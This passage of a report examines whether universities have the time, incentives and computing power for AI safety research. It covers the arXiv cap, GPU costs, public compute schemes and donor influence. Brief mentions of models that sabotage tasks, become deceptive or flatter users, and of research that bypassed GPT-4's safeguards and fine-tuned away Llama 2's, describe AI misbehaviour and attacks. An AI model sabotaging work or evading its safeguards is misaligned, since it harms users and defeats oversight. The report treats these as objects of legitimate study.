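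*Studying People to Study AI* asked people how much various obstacles had hindered their research on human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of money 2.3, while effects on careers and on publication each scored about 1. This suggests the forum's critics overstated the pressure to publish, at least for this kind of work, though that pressure may itself contribute to the lack of time. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because he could finish one in a few months.

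Cost also favours computational work over studies of people. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Advisers can also discourage students from pursuing the questions they think important. One interviewee's adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, so she planned to work her questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

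Some of the neglect comes from academics' own preferences. For serious, current risks, social researchers in the survey rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than methods without them, such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers' preference for studying people was 0.32 points weaker. Since 71 percent of the sample worked in academia, the difference between the two groups cannot come only from companies.

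Peer review can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that a paper studies. AI researchers avoid the wait by posting preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Cheng and colleagues posted theirs in October 2025, months before *Science* published the final version.

### The cap on preprints

Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server where volunteer moderators check submissions for relevance and basic scholarly standards. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at a time. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), called the cap a "stopgap" while staff improve their procedures. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools.

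According to Gault (2026), moderators were seeing more thin papers and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small group of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. The cap followed other restrictions. About a year earlier, arXiv had stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough.

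Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap ties the pace of science to the free time of volunteers. A researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Even rejected submissions count towards the cap. But a careful experiment on hundreds of people rarely produces two papers a month. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

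The author cap is therefore a small obstacle for most university safety research, though a lone researcher who reports quick tests of each new model could reach it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have an alternative because they already publish research on their own websites, where they can count on an audience. The cap has not yet reduced total submissions, and moderators and readers still have limited attention. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month.

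### From discovery to curation

In January 2026, Chesterman and Loy argued that that scarcity gives universities a new purpose. They wrote that universities cannot compete at the frontier, so they should concentrate less on making discoveries and more on deciding which ones deserve trust. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they have an interest in finding universities a role.

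They propose three kinds of work. The first is judging research quality. They regard counts of papers and citations as crude measures that become meaningless once AI can produce papers cheaply, and they want universities to hire and promote people for sound, repeatable work. The second is curation, which means keeping reliable records of where data came from, how researchers trained a model, and what part AI played in a paper. The third is acting as a counterweight to companies by examining their claims and hosting public evaluations of their models.

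If a department promoted people for replication, a researcher could build a career on checking whether a safety result still held for the latest model. This would change some of the incentives that the forum's critics disliked. But universities would have to make that change themselves, and many still judge researchers by how many papers they publish.

The proposal is also limited as a plan for safety research, because curators can check only claims that somebody has already made. If Cheng and colleagues had only checked company papers on sycophancy, they might have confirmed why models flatter people without learning that the flattery made users less willing to end a quarrel. Chesterman and Loy leave room for original studies like theirs, since they also want universities to pursue inconvenient questions. They also worry that researchers who hand routine analysis to AI will lose the skills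 that judgement requires. Universities that gave up discovery would face a similar risk, because people learn to recognise a bad experiment partly by running experiments themselves.

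## How much computing power safety research needs and universities have

The third premise is that universities can get enough compute. Companies have far more of it, but much safety research needs little.

### The size of the gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6 percent, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. The list is not a full count of AI models. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. Stanford, one of the two most productive universities, made 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while OpenAI made 19 in 2025 alone.

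The hardware gap has been widening too. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 2020 and 2025 the capacity of large American computing clusters grew by about 18 percent a year at universities, 43 percent at national laboratories and 78 percent in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply university capacity by 2.3 and industrial capacity by about 18. The estimates are rough, since the speeds the paper gives for the laboratories' fastest machines in 2020 and 2024 imply growth of about 72 percent a year, not 43.

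Most researchers can use only a small part of a cluster. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and one respondent said the wait for a GPU could reach two or three days. The survey recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

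*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on that survey in November 2026, but conference papers offer newer evidence. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the papers from 2025 that gave a GPU count, 36 percent used one or two GPUs and only 12 percent used nine or more. The median paper's hardware was about 14 times as fast as in 2020, mainly because researchers had newer chips and somewhat more of them. Some of these papers came from companies, which tended to report more powerful hardware.

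A few universities have much more. Stanford has a shared cluster of 248 H100s, Nvidia GPUs that companies also use to train large models. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* page lists 1,144 GPUs at Harvard. Texas A&M spent $45 million on what it calls the fastest university supercomputer in the country. UT Austin has more than 5,000 GPUs, with more than 1,000 reserved for its Center for Generative AI, according to its *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025). By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined power of about 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI. Five thousand H100s would be about 0.03 percent of that.

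Universities also differ greatly in their resources. Ahmed and Wahed coined the term "compute divide" in 2020 to describe a split between large firms and non-elite universities, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). They had analysed 171,394 papers from 57 conferences. More recently, Allen and Taufer found that research spending at the best-funded American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the poorest barely changed. One professor in the 2024 survey taught at a liberal arts college whose only GPUs were four in a desktop computer. If only a dozen rich universities can check a company's claims, fewer rival universities will be able to catch one another's mistakes.

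### What each kind of research needs

A price per GPU-hour lets us compare the cost of different kinds of research. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving a machine with eight A100s (an older Nvidia GPU) from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, or roughly $1.85 per GPU-hour. Buying the machine would cost less than $200,000, or under 60 cents per GPU-hour if it ran constantly for those five years, plus electricity and staff.

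The table uses the rental price. The two training times come from tests by Khandelwal and colleagues. The other rows are hypothetical projects of a size many academics could manage.

| Kind of research | Example | University GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A proof about when one AI system can reliably check another | Almost none | Almost none |
| Testing through a paid interface | 1,000 attempts at long tasks, at $10 each | None | $10,000 |
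| Interpretability on an open-weight model | Eight GPUs for a month | 5,760 | $11,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Ten runs, each on four GPUs for two days | 1,920 | $3,600 |
| Training a small model from scratch | One billion parameters, on four A100s for 18 days | 1,728 | $3,200 |
| Training a larger one from scratch | 6.9 billion parameters, on four A100s for 170 days | 16,320 | $30,000 |

Theoretical research is cheap because the main expense is the researcher's salary. That could change if theorists hand more of their work to AI systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that two equally able researchers with unequal computing budgets will produce unequal bodies of work, and that hiring committees will attribute the difference to ability.

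Testing a closed model through a paid interface uses the company's GPUs, so the university needs money instead of hardware. The cost depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 attempts. At $10 each, those attempts would cost $30,000, and measuring the rate precisely would cost much more. Chen and colleagues caution that studies of this kind can look as if they need no compute, but they depend on a great deal of compute that somebody else controls.

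Memory often limits interpretability research. Researchers feed text to a model, record the numbers it computes internally, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception. They then alter those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This requires loading the whole model into memory. Each parameter (one of the model's weights) usually takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters occupies 64 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A model with a trillion parameters occupies 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 such GPUs. Storing the parameters less precisely saves memory but slightly changes the model under study. In the 2024 survey, 41 percent of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which would have kept them from studying the largest open-weight models however long they waited.

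Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to test whether a few hundred harmful examples are enough to undo its safeguards. It takes more memory than running the model because the GPUs must also store a correction for each parameter. A single run can be short, but a convincing experiment needs several runs with different data, plus a comparison model fine-tuned on harmless examples.

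Training from scratch lets a researcher change one part of the process and see what difference it makes. For example, she could train two models identically, except for leaving text about dangerous viruses out of one model's training data, then test both on the subject. Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate the value of such experiments with the image recognition model CLIP. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training method, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the method mattered less than they had thought.

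Universities can train small models for such work. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues tested many combinations of known techniques for saving memory and time, and found one that could train the same model in 72 GPU-days, or 18 days on four A100s. With standard settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days.

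Most published research uses the methods that need less computing power. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's chatbots. Nearly half the papers studied how finished models behave, 36 percent studied further training such as fine-tuning, and 13 percent studied training from scratch. The median paper used four GPUs, and only the papers on training from scratch used significantly more than the others. The sample was not limited to safety research, but its papers on security used no more GPUs than the rest.

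### A training run on four GPUs

The largest training runs are far beyond any university. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and each GPU carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rate that allows for the time a modern chip spends waiting for data. On one GPU, the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million GPU-hours. Four GPUs would need nearly 2,000 years. Harvard's 1,144 would need about seven years if they all ran at this rate and nobody else used them. To finish in 100 days, the company would need about 29,000 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a pair of H100s at $60,000 in 2024, so that many would cost about $870 million, although the company could use them again for its next model.

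The month of interpretability work in the table takes 8 × 30 × 24 = 5,760 GPU-hours. The training run uses about 12,000 times as much.

A university therefore can't repeat a frontier training run to find out which step made a model deceptive, or whether safety training works as well as the developer says. It can run the experiment on a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one. A university can test whether a finished model will help someone attack a computer network without repeating the training, but it needs permission to test the model, enough money for many attempts, and staff who know how to design the test.

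On this evidence, a reasonably well-funded university group has enough compute for most kinds of safety research. That is less true at poorer universities, and some important questions require more compute than any university has.

### Does more compute buy more influence?

Universities could have enough compute to do useful work and still have little influence on the field if the researchers with the most compute got the most attention. Hao and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Institutions with more total processing speed tended to produce more cited papers, though the number of GPUs alone made less difference. The researchers also compared accepted papers with 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The rejected and withdrawn papers had used less compute on average, but the two groups' compute use overlapped almost completely.

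The study's abstract links compute to citations, while its website, MIT's *Chasing Compute*, links it to acceptance by conferences. The acceptance data come from only one conference, and the compute data have large gaps because only about 17 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. When the researchers asked authors directly, 46 percent of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than their papers stated.

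Chen and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with a larger sample of NLP papers. They measured each paper's capability, *C*, by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the peak speed of each GPU. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by capability had 84 to 90 percent of the sample's total capability, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. If compute had made no difference, these papers would have had about 20 percent of the citations, so their advantage was modest.

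Chen and colleagues then ranked each paper by citations against others on the same topic from the same year, and fitted a regression of roughly this form:

citation percentile = *a* + 3.52 × log₁₀ *C* + (venue, topic, team size and other controls)

Ten times the capability therefore went with a rank about 3.5 places higher out of 100. Adding capability to the model explained only another 0.4 percent of the variation in rank. Allowing for the authors' earlier citations shrank the link a little further, which suggests that well-known researchers tend to have both more GPUs and more readers.

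If that holds more widely, hardware alone probably doesn't explain the large corporate lead in citations that Strauss and colleagues found. Companies' reputation, staff and the popularity of their models may explain more of it. But the NLP sample leaves out company technical reports, which describe some of the largest training runs.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University earlier surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. They named talent more often than compute as a reason for a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took on. Academics spent less money on compute than company researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and most did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry. However, academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their compute needs were growing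 faster than their access.

The evidence against the importance of compute overlooks research that academics never attempt. In an interview with AIhub, a member of the CSET team suggested that academics worried less than expected about compute because those without much of it had already settled into subfields that didn't need it. A survey of what limits people's projects will miss the projects they gave up considering years ago. The NLP study compares papers with others on the same topic, so it can't detect whether a shortage of GPUs keeps academics away from a topic altogether.

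This matters more for safety than for citations. An academic who can't afford to study how dangerous abilities emerge during large training runs may have a successful career studying something else. The public would then have no independent account of those runs, and the citation data would not show the gap.

### What falling prices change

The cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling as chips improve and developers get more from each operation. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It has about 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than the estimated three trillion in xAI's Grok 4, yet it achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected its training data carefully. At two bytes per parameter, loading Grok 4 would take 75 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the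 OLMo model fits on one. An interpretability researcher with four GPUs can therefore study abilities that once required a large company's cluster.

Companies benefit from the same improvements, however, and they have more money to spend on them. Suppose a company spends *R* times as much as a university on a project, and the cost of reaching any given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A university with a fixed budget will be able to match the company's present result after

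*L* = log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

If *R* is 12,000, as it is for the training run and the month of interpretability work, and costs fall tenfold each year, the university would be about four years behind. If costs fell faster, the delay would be shorter, but the company could still do 12,000 times as much at any given moment. At the tenfold rate, the delay would lengthen by about two months a year if *R* grew by about half each year, as the cluster growth rates from Shu and colleagues imply.

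Four years is a long time to wait for a judgement on a model's safety. A university could reproduce the model and discover how it acquired a dangerous ability, but by then the public would have been using that model and its successors for years. The delay matters less for research on lasting questions, such as why models flatter their users, because an older model may serve nearly as well.

Not all hardware prices fall. StoreHub (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose by about 90 percent in one quarter in early 2026, as AI companies bought up supplies, and that the price of enterprise flash storage roughly tripled. A university with a fixed equipment grant could suddenly buy less with it. Public schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lends computing to researchers, can reduce the impact of such price rises.

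The price of last year's model is of limited use in budgeting for a university that tests new models through a paid interface. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the most capable models may become more expensive even as older abilities get cheaper. Newer models can also work on longer tasks, so each attempt may use more compute. A safety test that cost $10,000 last year might cost a few hundred dollars to repeat on the same model, but $10,000 or more on its replacement.

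## Public and donated computing for academic research

A university that cannot afford enough computing may be able to borrow it. Several governments now run supercomputers for academics, and some companies and charities donate time on theirs. A group of AI governance experts argued in *Future of compute review*, a submission to the British government, that giving academics more computing would improve scrutiny of commercial research. This benefit depends on whether safety researchers get the computing and how much say donors have in how it is used.

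### The American plan

NAIRR began with a task force that Congress ordered in 2020. In its final report in January 2023, the task force proposed a national system that would give researchers access to computing, data and software, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would have paid for the resources, with new purchases every two years to keep them up to date. A separate organisation would have run the system for $55 million to $65 million a year.

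Congress did not approve the money for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR permanently in law, passed committees in both chambers in 2024, but neither full chamber voted on it before that Congress ended. Its House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025.

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched a smaller pilot version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) described the pilot as a preparatory step towards a full NAIRR. It mostly pools existing resources. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners were contributing computing, data, models and expertise. One partner,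 the cloud company Voltage Park, describes its donation of a million hours on H100 GPUs, equivalent to running about 114 GPUs for a year, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. In September 2026 NSF chose the supercomputer centres at San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin to run a new NAIRR operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years.

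The centre will get about $7 million a year, roughly 12 percent of the running costs the task force expected for a full system. NSF's terms bar it from spending the award on computers for researchers and from running the competitions that decide which machines join NAIRR. Its staff will build a single web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. This should make NAIRR easier to use, but NAIRR's capacity will still depend on other federal grants and donations. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, and continued funding depends on NSF's priorities and the money available.

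### Applying to NAIRR

An academic who wants NAIRR computing writes a proposal of less than three pages. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers assess the proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team has the right experience and needs the resources. A committee then matches successful proposals to particular machines and may grant less than the team requested. Applicants hear back within three months, and setting up an account takes another one to three weeks.

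The applicant has to show how she calculated the computing time she is requesting. Suppose she wants to fine-tune a model 30 times to find out which kinds of data weaken its safeguards. If a trial run uses four GPUs for 20 hours, she would ask for 4 × 20 × 30 = 2,400 GPU-hours. A researcher who has no machine for the trial run can first request a start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes no more than two weeks to review.

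Users must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, though most resources don't require American citizenship. They must finish their project within 12 months and make the results openly available. The project needs an AI component, but users may come from any academic field.

Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 H100s or similar Nvidia chips on five federally supported machines, plus roughly 900 older A100s. If the newer chips ran constantly, they would provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 2,000 projects the size of the interpretability study costed earlier, which used eight GPUs for a month. NAIRR's users get less because a separate NSF programme also allocates time on some of the machines.

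By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch counts about 900, including educators, across all 50 states. NSF had counted just over 400 research teams and educators after the first 18 months, so use more than doubled in the following year.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which consisted of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* puts Isambard-AI at about 5,448 Nvidia chips in July 2025, four times the number of newer chips on NAIRR's federal machines. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* says that Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs and that projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now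 lists a machine called Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn.

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the AI Research Resource (AIRR) for the government, and Salmon (2026) reports the main findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and universities were the heaviest users. The evaluators called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", and most users they surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to new products, services or other innovations.

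These results come from people who had obtained computing, so they are weak evidence about those who applied and failed or never applied. They also measure success largely in economic terms. A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing, but a study that led a regulator to delay a dangerous model might produce no measurable return.

Academics can apply through a "Gateway" route for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for the three months, which would cover the month of interpretability work but not any experiment that needs hundreds of GPUs for weeks.

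The government plans to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030, as part of up to £2 billion of spending on public computing. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but saw signs that demand was starting to approach the limit. One cause is Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives start-ups time on the same machines. Academic safety researchers will have to share the new capacity with companies that the government hopes will grow.

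Salmon also reports a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. If the first figure refers to British use, it is hard to believe, because that much computing would take nearly four million H100s running constantly, or more than a fifth of the computing power of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year.

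### State and Canadian schemes

California has a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 provides for a consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California, and to report by January 2027. Under the law, CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". But the provision takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it.

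New York moved faster by restricting who could take part. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the Empire AI consortium in January 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, and its first machine began operating at the University at Buffalo later that year. Its founding members include the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University, and researchers outside the member institutions can't apply on their own.

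In December 2024 the Canadian government set out how it would spend up to C$2 billion on AI computing. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, which academics can expect to use. The rest was for commercial data centres and for helping smaller businesses buy computing.

| Scheme | Size | Status | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 1,360 H100-class GPUs on federal machines, shared with other users, plus donations | Pilot since 2024, operations centre since September 2026 | Researchers at eligible US organisations |
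| AIRR (UK) | About 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, plus a Cambridge machine | Running since July 2025, with twentyfold growth planned by 2030 | Academics, companies and public bodies with projects in the UK |
| CalCompute (California) | Not yet fixed | Design report due by January 2027 | Not yet fixed |
| Empire AI (New York) | More than $400 million at launch | First machine running since 2024 | Member institutions |
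| Canada's compute strategy | Up to C$2 billion, half of it for public machines | Announced in December 2024 | Academics and businesses, through separate programmes |

Of these schemes, only CalCompute makes safe AI part of its central purpose, and it is the furthest from having a computer.

### Nvidia's pledge

The largest offer of computing specifically for academic safety research comes from a company, Nvidia. In October 2026 it promised $250 million of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Five days earlier it had promised American science four times as much. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the British pledge was for access to computers, not cash, and that no part of it was under contract. Nvidia had yet to choose the suppliers or agree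 terms with them.

At a price of *p* dollars per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would keep

*N* = 50,000,000 ÷ (8,760 × *p*)

At $3 an hour, a plausible rental price for an H100, Nvidia's gift would cover about 1,900 GPUs running constantly for a year. At $2 it would cover about 2,850, and at $6 about 950. Nvidia valued the gift itself, and if it used a high list price, researchers would get fewer hours than the headline figure suggests.

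Even 950 GPUs would be a lot for a field in which the typical paper uses a handful. At $3 per GPU-hour, the pledge would buy 16.7 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 2,900 of the month-long interpretability projects. The hypothetical frontier training run from the previous section would need 69 million GPU-hours, more than four years' worth.

Most of the computing is for the wider British safety community, but a share will go to Imperial College London and two new research labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, which Dina says are at Oxford and University College London. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, reported that the college had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

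Nvidia will provide the computing through its cloud partners, on its own chips. The planned work on agents will use Nvidia's OpenShell software and its Sentry reference design. Researchers who build their experiments around these products may find it hard to move elsewhere when the five years end.

### A cluster reserved for safety

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a smaller scheme that has already produced results. *CAIS Compute Cluster*, published by the center, describes 80 A100 GPUs, more than 150 active users and about 100 papers. The center's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, instead describes 256 A100s, mainly for professors. At the $1.85 per GPU-hour used earlier for A100s, renting 80 would cost about $1.3 million a year. Nvidia's pledge is nominally worth nearly 40 times as much each year.

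Users of this cluster have about half a GPU each on average, yet some of them have published the kind of research that an independent judge would need to produce. One group found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another spent a few hundred dollars to remove most of the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2, which then refused less than 1 percent of harmful instructions. The second result is directly relevant to whether a company should release a model's weights.

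The list also shows how loosely people use the word "safety". It includes VisualWebArena, a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites, and a theoretical paper on how models learn from examples in their input. Both may help safety researchers, but they could equally help a company build a better product. Anyone who reserves computing for safety research will have to decide whether work like this qualifies.

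The Center for AI Safety's cluster is closed to new applications from outside, so academics can use it only if they already have access.

### Dependence on donors

Donors can withdraw the computing they provide. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in the NAIRR pilot. If a supplier paused its service during a long experiment, the research group would have to move its data and software to another machine and might lose months.

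Donors can also see who is applying, because every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the committee that matches NAIRR projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners. This protects a researcher who plans to run an open-weight model on a federal machine, but not one who wants to examine a closed model with credits from its developer, since she has to request that company's contribution.

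These arrangements are still better than a private deal between a professor and a company. Independent reviewers choose which NAIRR proposals deserve support before the donors' representatives help match them with computing resources. If every private partner left, the federal machines would remain. The arrangements are therefore safest for research that needs computing power but not a company's permission, which includes most work on open-weight models.

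Nvidia's interests differ slightly from those of a company whose model is under test, because it sells chips to many AI developers. It gains when the industry grows and could lose if safety findings slowed that growth, but it would lose little if one customer's model failed a test. If a flaw turned up in an AI agent, companies might even spend more on security. The greater risk is to researchers' freedom to choose their questions. A programme on securing agents will fund research on how to deploy them safely, but probably not on whether companies should deploy them at all.

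The British schemes have such ties too. Nvidia is an official partner in AIRR and supplied Isambard-AI's chips. This gives Nvidia a commercial interest in the scheme's expansion, though not obviously in the results of any one experiment.

### Which universities benefit

Public computing could be most useful at universities that have almost none of their own. NAIRR aims to give equal access whatever the size or type of an applicant's institution, and its proposals are short enough for a small department to write quickly. It has reached all 50 states, which is some evidence of success, but one large university could still have most of a state's projects. In Britain, 43 universities averaged nearly ten projects each, but a few of them could have had most of the projects.

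NAIRR's criteria may favour researchers who already have computing power. Reviewers consider a team's experience, and Dahan and colleagues warn applicants that they must show they can work at the scale they propose. A professor who has only used two GPUs will struggle to show that she can manage 200. The start-up allocations are a sensible answer, since they let her test her software on a borrowed machine before making a larger request.

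Other programmes concentrate computing more deliberately. Empire AI serves its members, and the institutions that Nvidia named in Britain already attract plenty of research money. Giving a large cluster to a few strong groups may produce better experiments than dividing it among hundreds. But the rival researchers who repeat those experiments are more useful if they don't all work at the same few universities or depend on the same donor.

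### Science before safety

Safety has become less prominent in NAIRR. The first call for proposals, in early 2024, was mainly about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the NAIRR Pilot's instructions put fit with that theme first among the criteria for judging proposals. By May, the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) listed safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of several priority subjects, alongside cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and the climate. In January 2026 the closest focus area combined AI for scientific discovery with "AI interpretability, security and trust", and the word "safety" was no longer on the list.

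The official reasons for the programme have a similar emphasis. NSF's call for an operations centre began with the need for "unchallenged U.S. leadership in AI". The centre's deputy director told Bruch that its work fitted the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Meanwhile, NSF has cancelled grants in neighbouring fields, including projects on detecting deepfakes, in mass terminations that began in April 2025, according to Government Executive.

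Neither NSF nor Bruch divides the 800 to 900 projects by subject, so their totals don't show what share concerned safety. NAIRR publishes a list of its awards, which someone could classify by subject. The count would depend heavily on the definition of safety, as the papers from the Center for AI Safety's cluster show. A project on why a medical model makes mistakes might count as safety, medicine or both.

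A change in official priorities does not have to shut safety researchers out. NAIRR still says it wants interpretability research, and Dahan and colleagues give testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. An applicant can describe the same experiment as work on trust instead of safety. But she has to compete with hospitals and materials scientists under criteria that reward near-term progress, so she may do badly if she wants to study a danger that may not appear for several years.

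Reserving a fixed share of computing for safety research would protect academics who work on it, but it would also encourage people to relabel ordinary projects as safety research. Reviewers with expertise in AI safety could catch some of this, but they would need to be free of ties to the companies and research groups concerned.

### Size and speed

None of the public schemes has computing power close to that of a frontier company. The 1,360 newer chips on NAIRR's federal machines would take nearly six years to complete the hypothetical training run, and Isambard-AI's chips would take about a year and a half. Both estimates assume that nobody else uses the machines.

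The comparison matters less for tests of finished models. Isambard-AI alone could provide nearly 4,800 grants of 10,000 GPU-hours each year if it did nothing else. The limits on individual projects may matter more than total capacity, because a group that wants to compare several large models trained in different ways needs a large allocation all at once.

Delay is another problem. If a NAIRR applicant waits three months for a decision and three weeks for an account, the model she wanted to test may have a successor by the time she starts. Early in the pilot, reviewers responded every two weeks. A regulator who needed a second opinion before a model's release could not wait for the current process. Universities could keep some capacity free for urgent tests, but idle GPUs are expensive and look wasteful in a scheme's accounts.

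With these schemes, the third premise holds for most research on finished models and open weights, at least for academics who can plan ahead, but not for experiments on frontier training. No current or planned public scheme in these countries would change that soon.

### Reserving part of the companies' own computing

Some proposals would use AI companies' computers instead. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of computing for customers and for "transparent" safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reviews these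 proposals and asks who should bear the cost.

The wording of OpenAI's promise matters because the company promised 20 percent of the computing it had in 2023, not of whatever it might own later. If the total grew 2.5-fold each year, that amount would be about 1.3 percent of the total after three years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing.

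Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models a company that divides its computing among research to make AI more capable (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

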